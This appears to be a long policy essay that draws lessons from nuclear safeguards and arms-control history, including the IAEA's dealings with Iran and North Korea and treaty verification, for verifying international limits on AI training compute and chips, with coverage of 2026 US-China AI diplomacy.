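The fourth-stage penalties matter little to a country that doesn't need the agency's help. Serious punishment depends on the fifth stage, where Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States can veto it.

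The Board can act without proof that a country is building a bomb. According to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, it is enough that the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The negotiators chose this wording because they doubted that inspectors would ever find conclusive proof. A country must get a reasonable chance to explain itself, but it cannot escape a finding by refusing to cooperate. AI rules could use the same test for a large group of chips whose owner will not account for their use.

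Lawyers disagree about whether the agency can judge nuclear material that a government has not declared. Arms Control Law's *The IAEA Applies Incorrect Standards, Exceeding its Legal Mandate* (2012) argued that the agency could lawfully judge only the material Iran had declared. Carlson's broader reading is more convincing, because otherwise a government could avoid the ban on diversion by not declaring the material.

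By 2022 the Board had reported six countries for non-compliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). The Board has some discretion because non-compliance has no formal definition. South Korea and Egypt had also failed to declare nuclear material or activities. The Board considered these breaches very serious but did not find either country non-compliant.

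### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material during the 1980s. Meanwhile, it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in buildings on a site the inspectors visited. They discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them the right to go almost anywhere. The failure to detect it earlier was a major reason for the Additional Protocol.

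With those powers, inspectors found and dismantled most of the programme during the 1990s. In March 2003 the agency told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revival, but it could not make governments believe this finding or act on it. The United States and its allies invaded anyway, partly on the grounds that Iraq was pursuing weapons of mass destruction, and afterwards found no active nuclear programme.

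In North Korea, inspectors spotted the problem early. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples suggested that it had done so several times. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's Board reported the country to the Security Council in April 1993. China, North Korea's neighbour and ally, opposed sanctions, and the Council only urged North Korea to cooperate.

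The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea, which agreed in 1994 to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze. The deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and declared its withdrawal from the NPT the following month. The Board reported it to the Council again, but the Council imposed no penalty until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Safeguards had given governments thirteen years' warning between the first report and the first test, and the freeze had stopped the plutonium programme for about eight of those years.

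### Iran

Iran's secret enrichment programme became public in 2002. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had not complied with its safeguards agreement, and in February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council. No permanent member used its veto this time, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. The United States and the European Union later added heavier sanctions of their own.

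The pressure led to a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for sanctions relief. If any one of the main parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The negotiators chose this arrangement so that a veto could block continued relief but couldn't stop the sanctions from returning.

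Inspectors reported that Iran was keeping to the deal, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year. By 2025 it had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 percent used in weapons. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

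On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions; Russia and China voted against. The next day Grossi told the Security Council that Israel had begun attacking Iranian nuclear facilities (*Director General Grossi’s Statement to UNSC on Situation in Iran*, 2025). An operation of that size takes months to prepare, so the vote probably did not cause it. American bombers joined the attacks on 22 June. In September, UN sanctions returned under the procedure in the 2015 deal after Britain, France and Germany complained, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

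The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Inspectors have since been unable to account for the enriched uranium, which they should normally check every month. The agency also does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant, which Iran had disclosed just before the strikes. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In November, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while American threats continued, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

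Later that month the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Force clearly set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but it also left other governments knowing less about a stockpile that could supply about ten bombs.

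### When an ally applies the pressure

Two other programmes ended without a penalty from the Security Council. In the early 1970s South Korea began secret work on nuclear weapons and arranged to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States warned that going ahead would endanger both the alliance and American help with nuclear power. South Korea gave up the purchase in 1976.

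Taiwan took longer to stop its work on separating plutonium. It promised to stop after American pressure in 1976 and 1977, but some of the work continued. In 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute who had been passing information to the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor that could have supplied the plutonium.

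South Korea and Taiwan both relied on the United States for protection from a hostile neighbour, so the threat of losing American support was more serious than anything the IAEA could have done. But an ally may have other priorities. During most of the 1980s, the United States kept sending aid to Pakistan while Pakistan worked on a nuclear bomb, because it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

The United States could put similar pressure on countries that depend on its AI chips or military protection, but not on China. No ally has that much influence over the United States.

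### Two readings of the "IAEA for AI"

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024), written before the strikes on Iran, treats the agency as a useful but limited model. Inspectors can establish facts that governments would otherwise argue about, but enforcement depends on the major powers. Wasil found the same pattern at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation suspended some of Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria prevented harsher action in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and the organisation opened no official investigation.

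Wasil thinks an AI agreement could be temporary, holding back the most dangerous development for perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years while researchers learn how to make advanced AI safe. The Iran deal is a discouraging precedent, because the United States left it less than two and a half years after it took effect.

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the June 2025 strikes, Brundage is more favorable to such an agency than many critics are. Countries share an interest in preventing rogue AI and AI-made biological weapons, so they might agree on minimum standards and let a trusted body audit everyone. But Brundage notes that "bombs are still falling" even though the IAEA had good access in Iran and few people doubted its main conclusions about the country.

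Brundage expects two problems with AI. One is the "last mile". Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel still disagreed about whether it had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, an AI agency could probably watch the ten largest data centres and still not know whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its research. The other is the time available to respond. The 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. The equivalent period for AI might be months, or only hours, and Brundage thinks nobody knows yet.

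Wasil and Brundage differ more over what to learn from the agency than over the agency itself. Wasil mostly asks how to keep the major powers committed, while Brundage asks what inspectors could not see even if the powers were committed. Both problems arose with Iran. The United States abandoned a deal that was working, and by 2025 the main dispute was over Iran's intentions, which inspectors could not measure.

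Zaidi and Dafoe have more basic doubts about the comparison. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what a nuclear weapon does, while the risk of an AI accident can seem theoretical or fantastic. A country that can reliably retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, but the gains from more capable AI may continue with no obvious stopping point. They also think the comparison favours AI in one respect, because today's great powers know more about each other and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946.

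### Uranium and chips

| | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many countries mine uranium, and several can enrich it | A few companies control essential steps |
| Amount that matters | Set largely by physics | Falls as algorithms improve |
| Ordinary uses | Mostly power, medicine and research | Much of the economy |
| Evidence of misuse | Missing material, radiation, traces in dust | Little physical evidence of what a chip has computed |
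| What a violator ends up with | Weapons, each of which needs its own material | A model that anyone with the file can copy |

The supply of chips would be easier to monitor than the supply of uranium. Brundage points out that the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing them. An agency could therefore record chips as they leave the factory, rather than search the world for ore.

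The comparison is much less favourable once the chips are in use. An inspector can learn something important just from finding uranium enriched to 90 percent, but a chip looks the same whether it has been training a dangerous model or recommending films, so inspectors would have to check what the chips are computing as well as count them. The threshold would also have to keep falling as algorithms improved, whereas the IAEA still uses the significant quantities for uranium that it published in 1980.

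Enforcement against a prohibited AI model is much less useful once someone has copied its weights. Bombing Iran's enrichment plants stopped them from producing more material, but bombing the data centre that trained the model would leave copies held elsewhere intact. Running the model widely would still take a lot of chips.

### States and companies

| | Nuclear technology | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
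| Who developed it | Governments, in the early decades | Mostly private companies |
| Secrets at risk from inspection | Mainly military | Commercial and, increasingly, military |
| Who must agree to inspection | The government | The government, which must then compel its companies |
| Who is under the strictest inspection | Countries without nuclear weapons | Would have to include the countries in the lead |

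Private ownership makes inspection harder, since a company may fear that inspectors will leak its methods to rivals. It also helps, because companies must obey domestic courts and regulators. A government that wants to comply can search a company's premises, fine it or shut down its computers, and no foreign inspector could do that to a government's own weapons programme. This advantage disappears if the government protects the company or is its main customer.

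The last row shows the most serious problem for an "IAEA for AI". The agency inspects the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states only under voluntary offers and at selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined the treaty, and inspectors check only particular items there. Full safeguards were designed to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, not to restrain those that already had them.

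The United States and China have the leading AI developers, so their position is much like that of the nuclear-weapon states. Under a copy of the IAEA system, inspectors would check other countries thoroughly but check those two only where they allowed it. When Washington and Moscow eventually accepted inspections of their nuclear weapons, they negotiated the terms directly with each other and sent their own inspectors.

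## Reaching arms control between rival powers

Direct agreements between rivals to limit their weapons, like those between Washington and Moscow, are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, find this puzzling, because two rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing on the balance of power that an arms race would produce anyway. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why these agreements are rare, because a government could prove it was complying by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time, but governments almost never allow this.

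### When inspectors see too much

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections strong enough to catch cheating can also show a rival how to attack. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but to confirm this, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had a reason to obstruct the inspectors even if he had no weapons to hide.

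Their mathematical model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. Leaving out a small discount for the future, the first state keeps to a deal if

[p + (1 − p) × d] × S ≥ p × G − k

- **p** is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period.
- **d** is the chance that monitors detect a programme that has not yet succeeded.
- **S** is the most the rival can offer as a reward for complying.
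- **G** is what the new weapon would gain, and **k** is what the programme costs.

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, since the rival withdraws the reward once it learns of the programme, whether monitors detect it or the finished weapon reveals it. Suppose S is 30, G is 100 and k is 2. If a secret programme has a 20 percent chance of success, monitors need at least a 50 percent chance of detecting it. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent, the required chance of detection rises to just over 90 percent.

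Suppose any inspections that could detect more than 70 percent of violations would reveal so much that the rival would be tempted to attack. A deal is then possible in the first case but not in the second. Without this danger, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could open up further.

Arms control inspections must detect violations without exposing secrets, and AI makes both harder. Rapid progress raises the chance that a secret project succeeds before anyone notices. Inspectors who examined a training run closely might also learn the developer's methods, or even copy the model's weights and so acquire the whole capability, which a missile inspector could not do by examining a missile.

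Based on the model, agreements may be easier to reach if they limit weapons rather than ban them. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides have many. Similarly, a rule that left both countries with strong AI might need less intrusive checks than a ban on a system that could decide their rivalry.

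### When military and civilian uses look alike

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask which technologies make this trade-off worst. They studied 24 military technologies, some split into periods, for a total of 29 cases. For each case, they assessed how easily an observer could tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy used the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widely used.

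| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: the best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **They look alike** | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970: a "dead zone" with almost no agreements |

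Anti-satellite weapons are an example of the dead zone. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban them. The Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The United States insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. Inspections might have settled the dispute, but they would also have exposed satellites that American forces depended on.

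Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too, and predict that efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". An AI system's code may be the only thing that shows whether it is for military use, and the same code may run in many other military and commercial products.

This prediction is stronger than the evidence for it. The dead zone contains five cases, including motor vehicles, and the researchers classified the technologies themselves. The two papers also disagree about why an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964 while the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American analysts had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but could not tell military rockets from civilian ones there. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting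 its military missiles in silos, where they no longer looked like space rockets.

Either explanation gives some hope for AI arms control, since monitoring can improve and a technology can move out of the dead zone. But satellites moved into the dead zone as they became more common and versatile, and AI seems to be doing the same.

### The argument from chips

An agreement would avoid part of this problem if it limited both military and civilian AI. Coe and Vaynman note in passing that governments between the world wars could have controlled tanks by banning all motor vehicles. Nobody would have had to tell a tank factory from a car factory, but the economic cost would have been enormous. A cap on training compute uses the same idea at a lower cost because it applies only to the largest training runs. Inspectors would look for big computing clusters and would not need to know what the models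 trained on them were for.

Big clusters need advanced chips, which are easier to track than uranium because so few companies can supply them. Besides TSMC and ASML, Koopmanschap and Barten list SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds another possibility, chips that can run models but are very inefficient at training them. If these worked, an inspector could recognise permitted computing by its hardware.

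There are two serious weaknesses. First, many verification methods work only if nobody can make chips in secret, so China would have to allow some monitoring of its chip plants. Second, Koopmanschap and Barten warn that as better algorithms lower the threshold, smaller secret factories could become useful to a violator.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that arms control for AI in general will probably fail, but argues that rivals could still agree to control the development of superintelligence. Its main thesis is that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. A government that believed this would expect little gain from cheating, and in Coe and Vaynman's model, less monitoring is needed when the gain from cheating is smaller. The argument depends heavily on governments holding that belief, but President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI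 wins".

The chip argument is therefore a good reason to think rivals could verify a cap on large training runs. It is a much weaker reason to think they could verify rules on how armed forces use AI, because running a trained model takes far less hardware than training one.

### Four precedents

| Agreement | What it counted | Who checked | How it ended or stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Large warships, by tonnage and gun size | Each country's own intelligence services | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936 |
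| US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties (1972–2010) | Launchers at first, later also missiles and warheads | Satellites, then also each side's inspectors | The last one, New START, expired in February 2026 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Nothing; it bans biological weapons outright | No inspectorate | In force, but the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Stockpiles, weapons plants and listed chemicals | An international inspectorate | In force; members had destroyed their declared stockpiles by 2023 |

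The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States equal battleship tonnage and Japan 60 percent as much. It needed no inspections, because battleships took years to build and the work was hard to hide. The British Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Navies responded by competing to build cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not limit, until a second treaty covered them in 1930.

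Arms control was much harder for armies and air forces. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how few weapons Britain had, and France might then have doubted its promise to defend France against Germany. A government that had exaggerated the strength of its AI industry might refuse inspections for a similar reason.

Large data centres, like battleships, are hard to hide, but they are much quicker to build. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power, and about four months as the record for any frontier data centre. A rival relying on its satellites would therefore have less time to react.

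SALT I relied on satellites to count missile launchers, which did not work for the smaller, mobile missiles that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors at its own most sensitive plants. The negotiators settled for much less, including constant monitoring of a single Soviet production site. A sensor there could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but the Americans judged that it could not hide enough to matter. AI negotiators could look for similar devices that check one agreed fact and reveal little else.

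**Biological weapons.** Companies and hospitals everywhere use equipment that can grow bacteria for either vaccines or weapons. Vaynman and Volpe count the Biological Weapons Convention as the only agreement in their "dead zone", and consider it a flawed institution because its verification problems are so serious. After joining, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Negotiations on adding inspections collapsed in 2001.

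**Chemical weapons.** Chemistry is widely used in industry, but armies used chemical weapons for only a few purposes, so inspections revealed few other military secrets. Chemical companies resisted the most, and negotiated limits on inspectors' access to protect their trade secrets. Inspectors have since visited thousands of private plants. This is an encouraging precedent for inspecting AI companies, though it would be less relevant to a company whose models were also important to its country's armed forces.

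Verification lets suspicious governments sign an arms control agreement, but the agreement lasts only if they continue to want it. Everyone could see that Japan was complying with the battleship limits in the 1920s, yet it left when it no longer accepted having the smaller navy. The Biological Weapons Convention has survived for half a century without inspectors, although one of its main parties was breaking it for much of that time.

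### After New START

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements in over fifty years. New START, the last one to limit American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

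When New START expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. The newspaper's source said there was no dialogue at all. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have started "yesterday", according to *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026).

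Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control talks. Putin said that the statement would not force countries to comply.

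China has little reason to accept equal limits on nuclear weapons soon. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. The United States and China are much closer in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead. That could make equal limits easier to accept, although the government that is behind may still hope to catch up first, and the leader may hope to extend its lead.

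### The American–Chinese talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing already had one understanding about AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) records that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met three times in the next round of diplomacy, and their governments described the results differently.

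| Meeting in 2026 | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| May, Beijing | Mainly business deals; chip export controls did not come up | The leaders agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI |
| September, Washington | An AI dialogue with a follow-up in November, and a channel for AI incidents | The incident channel; Xi wanted AI "always under human control" |
| November, Shenzhen | Humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI | Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks |

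The May meeting produced no signed text on AI, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Four days after it ended, China's foreign ministry announced that the two countries had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu) compares the two governments' statements on the summit as a whole and finds a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which both claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it.

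The most concrete results came in September. Both governments announced the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The channel is a sensible place to start because it requires no inspections, and both countries would want a warning if an AI agent escaped control or accidentally attacked the other's systems. But its value depends on details that a negotiator would want in writing, such as what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must report one and who answers the call.

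Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) expected only modest steps. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the United States and China both wanted to avoid a catastrophe, but that their competition made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

The November meeting is the hardest to interpret. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but neither government has published any terms. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention guardrails. It reports that Xi called for coordination on AI risks and attributes no remark about AI to Trump. On the same day, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, according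 to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bilateral guardrails would not necessarily contradict that warning, but without a published text it is unclear what either country has promised.

The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview he spoke of "major" military operations, which is a much narrower promise. The Xinhua account of the meeting mentions no agreement on military AI.

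If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes well beyond the one from 2024. But "involved" could mean that an officer approves every target or only that a general orders an operation that software then carries out. Neither country could check the other's practice without seeing inside its command systems, where the trade-off between transparency and security is probably most severe. For now, the understanding is based on Bessent's description, which binds neither country.

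### Tighter chip controls during the talks

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

China has been blocking chips too. Stan reports that Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or roughly 750,000 in total, but that Chinese customs was still stopping the chips in September. Bessent says this is because China wants to develop its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind.

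The restrictions give the United States something valuable to offer in return for limits on training, and they may keep China behind for longer. But they also give China a stronger reason to build a separate supply chain, and concentrated supply is one of the main reasons to think an AI agreement could be verified at all. The longer the two countries wait, the more Chinese chip plants would need monitoring under an agreement.

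Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Poor relations need not rule out an agreement, since an analysis in War on the Rocks of a broad range of past cases found that states had reached arms control both in tense periods and in better ones. A useful first test would be whether the two governments publish an agreed text on any of these subjects, even a short one about the incident channel.

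### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for them. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

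Three days later, Guterres repeated his call to "urgently launch negotiations" on a binding instrument, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Presumably he thought the Geneva decision did not go far enough.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology is in the dead zone, governments should regulate what people do with it rather than who may have it. The drafters could follow this advice by requiring a human decision before certain kinds of attack. They would not have to define a banned machine, which would be difficult because a software update can turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one. But other countries could discover a breach only after an attack, and perhaps not even then, since a drone's wreckage may not show whether a person approved its target.

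In 1995 governments banned laser weapons designed to blind people, without providing for inspectors. No army had used these weapons widely, and armies had little to lose by giving them up. Autonomous drones are already far more useful, especially where jamming cuts the link to a human operator, so armies would be much more tempted to break a similar ban on them.

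## Verifying that AI computing stays within the rules

A cap on training compute is one of the few AI rules that rivals could plausibly check on each other, because large runs need thousands of advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the checking into three tasks: tracking new chips until they reach a monitored site, checking that monitored sites obey the rules, and finding undeclared existing chips. They sorted the measures in eight proposals by task and found that the proposals concentrate on monitored sites and give less attention to new and undeclared chips. This gap is serious because inspectors who cannot find hidden sites see only the computing that a government chooses to show them.

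### Correct and complete declarations

The IAEA wants a country's nuclear declaration to be correct and complete. It is correct if the declared material is where the country says it is, and complete if the country has no other material. Iraq's declarations in the 1980s were incomplete.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, adapts an IAEA framework to AI. Companies would declare, in confidence, which large computing clusters they own and what they ran on them. Inspectors would then have to establish four things:

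1. Developers did the work they declared, with the models and data they named.
2. That work followed the rules, for example on safety tests.
3. Nobody used the declared clusters for other large jobs.
4. Nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

A declaration is correct if point 1 holds and complete if points 3 and 4 hold. A government that wanted to cheat would violate whichever point inspectors were worst at checking. If inspectors could catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 20 percent of hidden clusters, their chance of catching a careful violator would be about 20 percent.

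Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification. Each could in principle check all four points on its own, so using several would provide backup. If three independent layers each missed half of all violations, only one violation in eight would get past all three.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep a protected record of what they run | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
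| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides record the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place | Inspectors need a separate, trusted cluster to analyse the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
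| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Each government's agencies look for violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon because they need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the first three layers until researchers have made substantial progress. They designed the scheme for large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months. A much smaller job could go undetected because it falls within the sensors' margin of error.

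Ansari graded 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. Some methods appear at more than one level, depending on the version. These are the main ones:

| Readiness in April 2026 | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspection; cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring; analysis of customs data |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries; location checks by software; identity checks on cloud customers |
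| Needs research and development | Counting operations on the chip; cryptographic proof of training; secure hardware that certifies what a program did; remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only after several parties approve them cryptographically; network limits built into chips |

Ansari's main finding is a mismatch, since the methods that would help a treaty most are also the least mature.

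### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easiest to track at the factory. Ansari notes that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make advanced chips. Ownership is concentrated too. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Inspectors could therefore cover most of the world's supply by dealing with a few manufacturers and owners.

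A chip registry would give every advanced chip an identity number and record its movements from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a data centre and eventually the scrapyard. In the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, governments would normally refuse to let chips go to unmonitored buyers, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. They think this would work with today's supply chain because, as a last resort, governments could stop production at a handful of plants.

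Opinions differ on how soon a registry could exist. Ansari thinks it needs only engineering. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the nuclear agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. Krawec gives a low feasibility rating to a similar idea, a confidential "hardware inventory report" of each data centre's equipment, because no central body has the power to demand such reports. Both assessments can be right, since building a database is much easier than making companies fill it in.

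Inspectors also need to know whether chips stay where their owners installed them. Companies are ahead of diplomats on this. Nvidia now requires "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, 30 November 2026). The system covers more than 100,000 chips and relies partly on signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

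In the usual version of this method, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds must have come from less than 300 kilometres away. Delaying the reply can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Under a treaty, other governments would also have to trust the software, and Nvidia, which controls its own version, is an American company.

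The US Congress may require such checks for exports. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that it would require chip makers to include location technology. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes a version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise prepare for them. In mid-November negotiators were considering the bill as part of the annual defence bill.

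*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests that export checks could also serve as practice for a treaty. It rates video inspections of data centres and live video tours directed by an auditor as relatively established, and audits of how much computing power a cloud company supplies to its customers as novel. It considers all three relatively invasive, although video inspection is invasive only during setup.

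### Checking what declared sites run

The simplest way to monitor a declared site is to send inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspection is the only one of Ansari's six verification methods ready for use today.

Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. A power meter can show that a site is running heavy workloads, but a climate simulation also draws a lot of power for a long time, and Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring raises false alarms. At cooperative sites, software that uses several signals, such as power use and network traffic, has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested how well it works when the operator is trying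 to mislead it.

Inspectors could instead keep accounts of computing time, much as nuclear inspectors do for plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of confirmed work

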